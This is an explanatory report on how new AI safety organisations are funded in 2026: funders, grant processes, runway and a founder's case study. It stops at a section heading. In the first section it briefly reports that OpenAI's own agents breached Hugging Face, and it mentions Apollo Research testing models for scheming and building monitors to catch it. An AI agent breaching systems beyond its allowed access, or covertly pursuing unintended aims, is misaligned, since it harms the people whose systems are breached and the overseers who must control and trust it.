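# What early grants and accelerators do for new AI safety organisations

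## What is an AI safety start-up, and who pays for its first year?

An AI safety organisation exists mainly to reduce serious risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Those risks include AI systems that escape their operators' control, AI that helps someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid, and small groups using AI to take power they could not otherwise hold. Much of the work happens in established institutions: university groups, long-running institutes, government bodies, and the safety teams inside AI companies. An AI safety start-up is a young organisation that does the same sort of work on a much smaller scale. Its founders still run it, sometimes with a staff of two, and a donor or investor usually funds its first year because it has nothing to sell yet.

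AI safety start-ups do technical research, evaluation, policy work, training and product development. Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, does technical research, much of it on how to use AI systems safely when nobody can be sure of their aims. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators after OpenAI's own agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. SecureBio does evaluation. Its project to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm is one of 11 in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, in Geneva, works on policy, mainly on how governments can cooperate over advanced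 AI. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) trains people who want to become safety researchers. Goodfire, a San Francisco company, has a software product for inspecting and adjusting the inner workings of AI models. Many organisations do two of these things at once. For example, Apollo Research tests models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims their developers did not intend, and also builds monitors to catch it.

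### The vocabulary of a first year

The legal form founders choose determines whose money they can take. A nonprofit has no owners and cannot pay out its surplus, so it relies mainly on gifts and grants. A company can sell shares to investors who hope for a return. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose, which its directors must weigh against the shareholders' financial interest. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one. Founders can start before they have a legal entity by using a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives and administers the money for them, usually for a percentage.

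A seed grant is the first sizeable gift that lets founders work on the organisation full time, and follow-on funding is anything they raise after it. Funders use "seed" for very different amounts. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants at scale in 2026, offers "Seed Grants" of $20,000 to $200,000. Coefficient Giving, the largest donor in the field, uses "seed" for $2 million to $20 million and "pre-seed" for $200,000 to $2 million. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of AI safety funders last updated on 1 November 2026, lists both scales.

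Runway is the number of months an organisation can operate before its money runs out. Two founders with $200,000 who spend $16,000 a month on salaries, software and desks have twelve and a half months of runway. If the next funder needs three months to decide, the founders have to apply by about the ninth month, with whatever results they have by then.

Some of this money is given out by regrantors rather than a foundation's staff. A regrantor is someone whom a donor has given a budget to make grants using their own judgement. Manifund, a small funder and publisher, runs an online platform for regrantors. One of them, Marcus Abramovitch, leads a $500,000 fund there that mostly makes grants of $25,000 to $150,000.

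Two kinds of programme offer both money and help. An incubator helps people find an idea, a co-founder and first funding, often before any organisation exists. BlueDot's Incubator Week does this in five days in San Francisco, with up to $200,000 at the end for a pitch that BlueDot decides to back. An accelerator gives existing teams a fixed-length course of advice and introductions to funders, usually with some cash. Accelerators that back companies often invest through a SAFE, a simple agreement for future equity. The investor pays now and gets shares at a later funding round. The main attraction is that nobody has to agree on what a three-month-old company is worth. A SAFE commonly caps the valuation used to set the investor's share price. If an investor puts in $500,000 with a cap of $10 million, and that cap includes the investor's own money, the $500,000 turns into at least 5% of the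 company just before the new round's investors buy in.

### From one donor to a pool

For most of the field's history, new AI safety organisations had a single funder, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It began funding AI safety in 2015, when very few other philanthropists took the subject seriously. Because there were hardly any organisations to fund, it paid mostly for training programmes and young research centres. In 2019 it made its first grant, of $250,000, to what became MATS, then a side project run by students. The first MATS cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, as Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander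 Berger, recounts in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 to reflect its growing work for donors other than Good Ventures. Those other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed that year across all its causes. Its giving for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, wrote that many of its best grants had required staff to recruit a founder, or in effect to incubate the organisation, before there was anything to fund. In September 2026 it published an open call, *Project Tailwind*, for founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

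Other private donors have emerged alongside it. Longview Philanthropy advises very rich people on their giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money for Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, and lately for Moskovitz too. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, Astralis is a pooled fund with British and Swedish arms, and Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes quick grants for several donors at once. Three more funders arrived in 2026. Lightcone Commons lets a number of donors decide on grants together, and the GTR AI Safety Fund is the fund of the German investor Jan Beckers. The third is the AI grant programme of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation calls the programme "AI Resilience" and describes it as support for practical technical solutions.

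An organisation that gets past its first years can now draw on several of these funding sources at once. The research nonprofit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its funding commitments for 2025 came from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others.

Governments and AI companies also pay for some of the work, though rarely for a start-up's first year. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, leads the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The money comes from the British, Canadian and Australian governments, from donors, and from companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which put in £5.6 million. The first round drew more than 800 applications and funded 60 projects, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects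 to advance AI alignment research*. The three projects the institute chose to describe all belong to established researchers. Two are run by professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford, and the third by LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. The leading AI companies' joint AI Safety Fund, which gave SecureBio its grant, has a little over $10 million in all. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that manages it, is keeping the rest for narrowly scoped research projects.

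Investors are the newest source of funding, and some are also donors. Halcyon Futures, an incubator and grantmaker, offers nonprofits seed grants of up to $3 million and invests up to $5 million, sometimes more, in companies. Coefficient Giving also buys stakes in AI companies. By default, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in firms that its policy grants might affect.

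### The funders in 2026

The table gives Manifund's figures for AI safety giving and the basis for each 2026 number. Almost none of the 2026 numbers are final, and some are quite uncertain.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Stated plan, for catastrophic risks in general |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M (estimate) | $130M of grants in preparation, recipients unpublished |
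| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M (target) | Hiring material, since withdrawn |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M (upper limit) | Stated plan, all focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | unpublished | $100M (target) | Job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Results of its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M (forecast) | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M (estimate) | $40M (estimate) | Private communication to Manifund |
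| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M (estimate) | No published total |
| BlueDot Impact | almost nothing | $11M (estimate) | Extrapolation from giving to 1 November |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | unpublished | $10M (estimate) | €50M pledge over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M (estimate) | Extrapolation from giving to 1 November |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M (estimate) | Money its predecessor had left |

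These funders' figures add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals are rough, because the funders give to one another, so some money is counted twice, and because Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure comes from a public database that omits some of its grants. Coefficient accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total, so the field depends less on one donor than it did.

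First-year funding depends less on one donor's office than it used to, though much of the money may still come from that donor. Dustin Moskovitz put $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, nearly half the total, and he also helps fund Lightcone Commons. BlueDot, which makes its own grants, has a $25.6 million general support grant from Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. A founder who applies to four places in this table may be asking for the couple's money four times, although different people will read each application, which helps somewhat.

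The funders at the bottom of the table matter most to somebody starting out. BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund specialise in small and early grants, and together they expect to give about $23 million in 2026, a little over 1% of the total. A single Coefficient Giving grant, $160 million to an organisation called Resolution in July 2026, is about seven times as large. The Long-Term Future Fund, the longest-established of the small funders, gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. The Transformative AI Fund replaced it, starting with around $0.9 million and one full-time member of staff.

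Even 1% could start many organisations, because first grants are small. At $200,000 each, $23 million would start 115. The large funders make first grants too. About 40 people hold budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each to make quick grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Project Tailwind exists to start organisations. But no large funder publishes how much of its money goes to new organisations. The 1% also overstates the specialists' support for new organisations, because it includes BlueDot's $11 million, which consists entirely of grants to people changing career and "rapid grants" that average about $3,000. BlueDot publishes no total for its Seed Grants, so we don't know how much seed money reached new organisations in 2026.

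### The Anthropic money

These sums could soon look small. Anthropic went public on 18 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at that price, or about 60 times the table's 2026 total. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes two other sources of funding. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund, and employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, which the company matches with up to three shares for every one pledged.

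Founders of new organisations have good reason to discount this money heavily. Anthropic's filing calls the co-founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and they are not legally binding. The co-founders cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year, many employees cannot sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027, and the Public Benefit Fund has no timetable. Nobody has promised the money to AI safety, either. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) lists among the charities preparing for it GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, and Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals. If 1% of the co-founders' pledge went to AI safety over ten years, it would come to $112 million a year. That would be welcome, roughly like adding another funder the size of Macroscopic, but it would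 not transform the field's funding.

This funding also rises and falls with the AI industry, which the field exists to check. Berger expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole, but Stan points out that this forecast depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares, and that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' share prices. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, asked a handful of people who know the field how likely the leading AI companies are to lose 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One of them passed on an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI as well. If so, a crash would hit seed grants and follow-on funding together, and a start-up with six months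 of runway would have no other source of money. Astralis is one of the few funders with some independence from the industry, as it takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

### Three questions about a success story

An organisation's success five years after its first grant does not alone show that the grant worked. That depends on three questions: whether the support went to a good team, whether it changed what the team did, and whether what the team did reduced risk. MATS is a convenient case for considering them separately.

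Judged by growth, the 2019 grant plainly went to a capable team. But capable people often find another way if they don't get a particular grant, so a donor who is good at choosing them will see good results even from grants that made no difference. This is a selection effect, where people credit the support for results that came from the candidates' ability.

The counterfactual impact of the $250,000 grant is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the students had not received it. That impact was probably large in 2019, when there were hardly any other funders to ask. The same grant may well change less in 2026, when a team that one funder turns down can try a dozen others.

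MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full time in AI safety and security, but this figure doesn't measure how much their work reduces risk. Many of them work at the largest AI companies, and people in the field disagree about whether safety staff there make dangerous systems safer or help the companies build them sooner.

Berger's example is also subject to survivorship bias, the error of judging a group only by the members that are still visible. He chose MATS out of a decade of grants to show how early bets compound. A project that received $250,000 in 2019 and folded a year later would not have appeared in his letter.

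## How do funders choose which new organisations to back?

Founders looking for their first funding can answer a funder's published call, enter a round in which a panel compares applicants, or persuade one person who controls a budget. Some funders also decide that an organisation should exist and look for someone to run it. These routes differ greatly in speed, and each tends to miss a different kind of founder.

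### Calls for proposals

In a call for proposals, a funder publishes the subjects it wants to pay for, and its staff choose among the applicants. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) planned to spend roughly $40 million on technical research over five months through *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), mostly in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants could ask for funding for salaries, computing costs or a university lab, as well as seed funding to start a new research organisation.

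Applicants to Open Philanthropy first sent a 300-word expression of interest, which it aimed to answer within two weeks. It then invited the stronger applicants to send a research plan, a timeline, a budget and a description of how their organisation would work. For a small grant, staff expected to decide from those papers and one short video call. Larger grants took more discussion. The target was to decide about two months after the application, with legal checks to follow before any payment. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a $10 million call that closed in October, has a similar timetable, with a first answer within four weeks and a decision within eight. A team with four months of money left barely has time to wait for two such decisions in a row.

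A call for proposals mostly finds people who already want to do what the funder had in mind. Open Philanthropy told applicants that its list of 21 research areas leaned towards subjects its own evaluators knew. It starred its favourites and marked three areas where its standards would be especially high, including conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning systems far more capable than people. Grants for new organisations also faced more checks and a higher bar than other kinds of grant. Someone who wanted to start an institute around an original idea for making AI systems do what people intend therefore had to meet both higher standards.

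Some caution about backing new organisations makes sense, because funding one commits a donor to more than a single project does, and there is little to judge it by. But the founder of a new organisation also has the fewest alternatives, because no established institution is doing the work.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund separates the people who judge applications from the person who pays. Its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* provided for six "recommenders" on the main track and three on each of two smaller tracks, for freedom and fairness. For every applicant they want to fund, recommenders state how much good an extra dollar would do, given how much the applicant already has. This produces a curve that starts high if the first dollars matter a lot and falls to zero once the organisation has all the money it could use.

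Recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund draw curves showing how much they value funding each organisation, and Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main donor, values the recommenders in the same way to determine how much money follows each one's judgement. Software simulates the outcome, and the recommenders argue and revise their curves before anything is final, according to the fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and has been a recommender four times, explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that everyone takes turns giving money to whichever remaining opportunity they value most.

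Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each have $300,000 to divide among an evaluation start-up, a policy group and a training programme, in blocks of $100,000. The table shows how much each recommender values an applicant's first, second and third blocks. Only the relative sizes of these values matter.

| | Evaluation start-up | Policy group | Training programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, 7, 3 | 4, 2, 1 | 6, 5, 1 |
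| Ben | 8, 3, 1 | 9, 7, 5 | 4, 2, 1 |

Ana goes first and gives the start-up its first $100,000 block, which she values at 10. Ben gives the policy group its first block, which he values at 9. Ana and Ben then each give the same organisation a second block, which each values at 7. Ana values a third block for the start-up at only 3, so she gives her last block to the training programme (6). Ben gives his last block to the policy group (5). The policy group ends up with $300,000, the start-up with $200,000 and the training programme with $100,000.

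A committee that averaged Ana's and Ben's scores would have given all three applicants $200,000. The policy group does better under the S-process because Ben is keen on it, even though Ana hardly wants it. The fund designed the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them like, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*. That ought to suit new organisations, which seldom convince everybody, but it also means that one recommender's bad judgement can get a project funded.

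One flaw in taking turns is that Ana paid for all of the start-up's first block, even though Ben valued it at 8. Lightcone Commons, the newer platform built on the S-process, addresses this with a cost-sharing rule. Its founder, Oliver Habryka, explains in *Lightcone Commons* (2026) that when two people want to fund the same thing, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Ana and Ben would then each pay $50,000 towards the start-up's first block, leaving Ana $50,000 more for the training programme and Ben $50,000 less for the policy group. The start-up would still get $200,000, the policy group would get $250,000 and the training programme would get $150,000.

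Ben can undo this by pretending not to care about the start-up. He then pays nothing towards it, and the policy group is back at $300,000. Mowshowitz admits that people can game the system somewhat, but he thinks the others would notice. Donors outside the S-process face the same temptation. Lightcone Commons contrasts donors with investors, who want to be first into a good company because early money buys more equity. A donor would rather be last, because each dollar someone else gives to an organisation they both favour frees a dollar of the donor's own for something else. A founder can therefore have four interested funders who are all waiting for each other to give.

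The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process is slow, and the fund estimates that a whole round takes six to eight months. For its 2026 main round, it took applications until 22 April, planned to announce recommendations in September and expected to pay by the end of the year. Founders can apply only once they have incorporated a company or, for a nonprofit, obtained charity status or a fiscal sponsor.

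Before the panel considers its application, a new organisation in practice has to persuade one of the roughly 40 people who hold budgets for "speculation grants" to give it one of these quick grants. An applicant needs the grant no later than two weeks after the deadline to be sure of consideration, and more than 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had one.

The other weakness is that recommenders have little time to read applications. The fund expects about 30 hours from each recommender, and Mowshowitz's latest round had over 200 applications, which leaves less than nine minutes for each, even before any meetings. He has consistently spent more than the expected hours, sometimes several times more, and still thought the process "was clearly breaking down". Hurried reading probably hurts new organisations most, because a new team can be judged only on its application,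 whereas Mowshowitz had evaluated many of the applicants in earlier rounds.

Lightcone Commons is meant to fix much of this. Applicants answer four questions: what they are working on, what they would do with money, who is involved, and the logistics. Evaluators can skip subjects they don't know, and applicants don't need a speculation grant. The platform will find a fiscal sponsorship arrangement for individuals whose work counts as charitable. It took applications for its first round until 23 August 2026, aimed to announce recommendations two months later, and had decided the grants by November. Habryka wants a round every three months, and perhaps eventually every month.

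This system also has weaknesses. Staff give each application a star rating before the evaluators see it, and a low rating could prevent an unknown team from getting funded. Evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders give through them, so an evaluator whose recommendations bring in $5 million earns $100,000. This pays them to read applications carefully, but it also rewards them for persuading rich people.

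### Regranting and fast grants

Funders such as Manifund and BlueDot make the quickest grants, largely because one person can approve them without a committee. On Manifund, founders post a public proposal with a budget, and a regrantor who likes it can fund it within days. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025, totalling about $6 million, or roughly $26,000 each on average. BlueDot's rapid grants are smaller and aimed at individuals and new projects. In mid-2026, Manifund and BlueDot each had about one full-time person working on grants.

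The format also leaves room for odd ideas. In 2026, the AI researcher Leo Gao started a programme of $10,000 grants, with logistical help from Manifund. He asked for unusual, ambitious projects that other funders might hesitate to fund, and had made ten grants by the summer.

Bigger funders have added fast grants to their slow rounds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund pays most speculation grants within a month of approving them. Lightcone Commons lets funders give "direct grantors" a budget to spend at once. Habryka explains that if a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the panel in the next round also awards it money, the first $10,000 of that award goes back into the grantor's budget. Grantors can keep spending the same money if the panel later funds their picks, but otherwise they run out. This lets a team start before the panel meets, though it also rewards grantors for guessing what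 the panel will like.

When individuals can each make grants alone, the most optimistic among them tend to determine what gets funded. Suppose 40 people can each fund a project, and each has a 2% chance of mistakenly backing a particular bad one. If they all consider it and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them funds it is about 55%. This hardly matters for a $5,000 grant towards computing costs. It matters more when a project could do harm, say by publishing details that help someone make a pathogen, because one person can fund it even if the other 39 sensibly refuse.

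Regrantors also tend to fund people they have heard of. Manifund helps by letting strangers post public proposals, but a regrantor with a day job won't read all of them.

### Funders who recruit their own founders

Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind starts from gaps that the funder thinks somebody should fill. It published a list of initiatives and an open call, but it also takes ideas that aren't on the list. According to *About Project Tailwind*, the funder is also starting a talent scouts programme, offering a bounty for successful founder referrals, contacting more people directly, and arranging pitch days and workshops with other organisations. Staff at the leading AI companies are an obvious target, because Coefficient Giving thinks many of them could have more impact by starting their own projects.

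According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, staff invite promising candidates to send a proposal covering their track record, relevant abilities and what they want to build. Especially strong candidates can go straight to a short pitch meeting, and Coefficient Giving aims to decide and pay soon afterwards. Pre-seed money should last 9 to 18 months and seed money 18 to 36, but a team doing well after three months can ask for more. Founders don't need a legal entity for a pre-seed grant.

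The call automatically filters out proposals that aren't directly about catastrophic risks from AI, and submissions that Coefficient Giving's systems identify as AI-generated. The second filter will save staff a lot of reading, but it could also reject a proposal from a capable engineer who writes poor English and used a chatbot to correct it. Coefficient Giving doesn't expect to answer everybody, so the engineer may never find out that the proposal was filtered out.

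Coefficient Giving is unusually willing to discourage people in its recruitment drive, Tailwind. It tells anyone who can't commit considerable time over several years to consider joining an organisation instead. It asks everyone else to check whether an existing organisation would do the job better, since it may already have the expertise, relationships, reputation or access to something scarce. It strongly recommends talking to people who might already be working on the problem, and suggests using a pre-seed grant to do so. Someone who concludes that an existing organisation needs a new team can pitch that. A founder who spends $200,000 and nine months finding out that the organisation shouldn't exist may have used the money well, even though it would count as a failure in survival figures.

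The best-known example of a fast grant is Coefficient Giving's to Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. He plans an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million 12 days after the first conversation, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It had shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigating grantmaker.

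Tsimerman is about as easy a case as a funder will get. Anyone can verify a Fields Medal in a minute, and a famous mathematician is plausibly the right person to interest other mathematicians in a subject. His example therefore gives an unknown founder little reason to expect an answer in 12 days. A medal also doesn't show that its holder can hire staff or run an institute, and 12 days gives a funder little time to assess those abilities.

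Coefficient Giving approved that grant before it opened Tailwind to the public, so the grant did not result from the call. By early December 2026, three months after the launch, Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published any results, such as the number of submissions, the founders funded or the number of bounties paid. Even the first pre-seed grants should last until mid-2027, so evidence on what the organisations achieve will take longer.

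Recruiting founders appeals to donors who care about counterfactual impact. If a funder's staff thought of an organisation, found its founder and paid for its first year, it probably would not have existed without them. The danger is that the same few people choose both the problem and the person to work on it. A founder picked to carry out the funder's priorities is less likely to show that those priorities are wrong than an applicant with an unexpected plan.

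### Are grantmakers scarcer than money?

Recruiting founders takes a lot of staff time, and Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. It made this claim while announcing that it was "hiring aggressively", including for grantmakers, so it had a reason to emphasise the shortage. Lightcone Commons has a similar reason, since it charges donors for access to good evaluators. The claim may still be true, but these interests are a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

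Mowshowitz's account partly supports this. He ran out of time well before he ran out of applications. But the panel was also short of money, and he wrote that he would gladly have seen his choices get vastly more than the round had available.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures also suggest that a funder can give away a lot of money in few hours if it is willing to look less closely. The fund planned its 2026 main round around 12 recommenders and $14 million to $28 million, but gave $64 million. If 12 people had each spent the expected 30 hours, they would have directed about $178,000 per hour, or nearly $60,000 per hour if they had spent three times as long. If this quick reading is good enough, Coefficient Giving could relieve its shortage by copying it; otherwise, some of the $64 million went to the wrong places. No one has published a comparison of the two funders' grants that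 would show which is true.

Coefficient Giving can reply that the panels only choose among organisations that already exist and have applied. Working out what is missing, finding a founder and helping them begin takes far more time per dollar, and Coefficient Giving closed one of its calls for proposals in 2026 partly to free staff for this work. Its shortage of grantmakers is real, but it depends on what the funder chooses to have them do. The shortage has hardly limited its funding. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and reached $352 million in August 2026 alone.

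The shortage of grantmakers matters most to people who want small grants. If an investigation takes 40 hours whatever the sum, a $200,000 grant moves $5,000 per hour of staff time and a $10 million grant moves $250,000. A funder short of staff time rather than money will prefer the larger grant. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026, and they include large renewals. Its staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. For two founders who need $200,000, grantmakers may well be scarcer than money, and regrantors are the most practical way round the problem.

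### When one funder dominates

Coefficient Giving is still by far the largest donor, so a mistaken refusal there hurts a team more than a refusal anywhere else. The harm also depends on how much other funders agree with Coefficient Giving. Suppose any one funder turns down a good team 30% of the time. If four funders make their mistakes independently, the chance that all four turn the team down is below 1%. If the other three share the first one's opinions or follow its lead, the chance stays at 30%. Mowshowitz expects new donors to give much of their money to large regranting organisations that are bureaucratic, conservative and prone to "correlated mistakes".

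It's reasonable for other funders to follow the biggest one, since it has more staff than anyone else and may know something bad about the applicant. But outsiders often can't tell whether it turned a team down after careful review or was just too busy to respond, so a team can lose a second funder because the first was busy. Coefficient Giving doesn't promise to answer every Tailwind submission, and it expects to keep turning down even good proposals so that it can concentrate on its most important bets.

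Dependence also affects what people propose. Anyone who reads a list with starred favourites will be tempted to propose one of them. The safety researcher Dan Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complains that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition". He offers no data, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, raised a fair objection. Shlegeris thinks that one of the field's most ambitious programmes, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, was probably bad for AI safety overall because of what its researchers could have done instead. If he is right, a funder that had steered people away from it would have helped the field.

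The argument for a dominant funder is that it sees more of the field. Coefficient Giving has seen how hundreds of AI grants turned out, and often has private information about why. It can compare a proposal with most of the others in the field, while a regrantor compares it with whatever else arrived that month. It can notice when two teams have the same plan and introduce them. It can also start an organisation on the scale of Resolution, which a dozen small funders might never have managed together.

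These advantages are greatest for large grants and organisations with a track record. They matter less when two unknown people ask for $100,000, because funders have little to compare. An independent second opinion is more useful at that stage, and acting on it costs little.

Some donors now have people outside their own staff assess applications. Moskovitz does this when he gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. At Lightcone Commons, no funder or evaluator can veto another funder's grants. The evaluators still come from a fairly small circle. Mowshowitz serves on both panels, and Habryka's list of first-round evaluators for Lightcone Commons includes himself and two senior figures from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field. If that circle thinks a founder's approach is misguided, the founder may receive several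 refusals that all rest on the same opinion.

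## How far does a small first grant go?

How long a grant lasts depends on what the team has to buy once, such as legal advice and laptops, and on what it spends each month:

runway in months = (grant − one-off costs) ÷ monthly spending

Pay and computing make up most of a technical team's monthly spending, and both vary a lot. Timaeus, a small nonprofit that studies how structure forms inside neural networks as they train, advertised salaries of $70,000 to $140,000 in 2025. Anthropic pays its safety research fellows $3,850 a week, about $200,000 a year, and gives each roughly $15,000 a month for computing.

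Two founders with one-off costs of $5,000 could have a lean budget of about $20,000 a month or a larger one of about $60,000. On the lean budget, each founder earns $70,000 a year, payroll taxes and benefits add 15%, software and computing cost $4,000 a month, and everything else costs $2,600 a month. On the larger budget, each founder earns $140,000 a year and uses as much computing as an Anthropic fellow, and everything else costs $3,200 a month.

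The last two columns of the table subtract the wait for the next funder's decision, because work done during that wait comes too late for the application. The three-month wait is roughly Open Philanthropy's target plus legal checks, and the seven-month wait is the middle of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's estimate.

| Grant | Monthly spending | Runway | Work before applying (3-month wait) | Work before applying (7-month wait) |
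|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $20,000 | 2.3 months | none | none |
| $125,000 | $20,000 | 6 months | 3 months | none |
| $500,000 | $20,000 | 24.8 months | 21.8 months | 17.8 months |
| $50,000 | $60,000 | 0.8 months | none | none |
| $125,000 | $60,000 | 2 months | none | none |
| $500,000 | $60,000 | 8.3 months | 5.3 months | 1.3 months |

On the lean budget, a $500,000 grant is four times the size of a $125,000 grant but pays for about seven times as much work before the next application, because the wait for the next funder is the same length whatever the size of the grant. On the larger budget, even $500,000 leaves only five or six weeks of work before the next application if the next funder is slow.

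Founders can do better than "none" by living on savings or by getting the next grant from a regrantor. The table leaves out time spent raising money, which can make the outcome worse. If one of the two founders spends half of every week on applications, the team loses a quarter of its labour. *There should be more alignment driven startups*, an essay urging safety founders to copy ordinary start-ups, says that people in the field "raise too little, too late" and then fundraise when they should be working.

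Even a month without money can do lasting damage. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) compares American biomedical labs that all renewed a large government grant, but some of which received the money more than 30 days late. In labs that relied on one such grant, the delay made staff 3 percentage points, or about 40%, more likely to end up without a job in the United States. The delay had no effect in labs with several such grants. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, which suggests that people start leaving almost at once. One lab head recalled that a technician had already moved to another job by the time the money came.

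Most of the harm in these labs fell on students and junior researchers, while professors, who had long-term university contracts, were unaffected. Start-up founders are more committed than a technician, but they have no university to support them, and most begin with a single grant.

### Coordinal Research

Coordinal Research wanted to automate AI safety research. A researcher would ask, for example, for a published experiment to be rerun with one change, and the system would write the code, run it and send back a report. In May 2026, soon after he stopped working on it, co-founder Ronak Mehta described what happened. His account is one founder's view, and he deliberately says little about why his partnerships ended.

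Mehta finished the MATS research programme in autumn 2024, left his job as a machine learning engineer and joined the incubator Catalyze Impact. His first partnership there ended in January 2025, and he teamed up with Jacques Thibodeau, who was also in the programme. They spent much of the next few months applying unsuccessfully for grants from funders including Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and ARIA, a British government research agency.

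Coordinal Research also posted a proposal on Manifund, asking for a minimum sum to cover computing, at about $100 per research task, and a larger one to pay the team for six months. The founders were confident that they could win over other funders within three months. In April, a funder who had turned down both of their earlier pitches reconsidered after an email that took Mehta about three hours to write, and invested $125,000 through a SAFE. The founders had been unsure which legal form to choose, as Thibodeau explained that month in *What makes an AI startup net positive for safety*, and they set up a company partly because they hoped it could raise more money faster.

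They spent the money cautiously, holding cash back in case they changed direction or needed a lot of computing before the next fundraise. Each was using close to $2,000 worth of AI tools a month. Over the summer they ran workshops for MATS and built separate prototypes, and in September they joined an accelerator. Mehta and Thibodeau parted in October and had to sort out the company, which they owned equally. Mehta started working with a second co-founder in November, and those two parted in late January 2026.

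He then made a last push on his own, running his system on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Over a month, using about $30,000 of computing, he raised its average score from 0.547 to 1.624 after removing outliers. A score of 1 matches the benchmark's reference solutions. In mid-February he showed the public version of the product to a friend, who couldn't work out how to use it.

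Mehta was burned out by then and decided to stop unless somebody funded the work. He had been talking to Coefficient Giving since December, and it was interested in a budget for an organisation that would automate the replication of research. He asked for $1 million for a year to cover three engineers or researchers, the equivalent of two full-time contractors, a half-time operations chief and $250,000 of computing. Coefficient Giving declined in April, citing too little research experience. The company still exists on paper, but nobody is working on it.

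### Can a small grant do harm?

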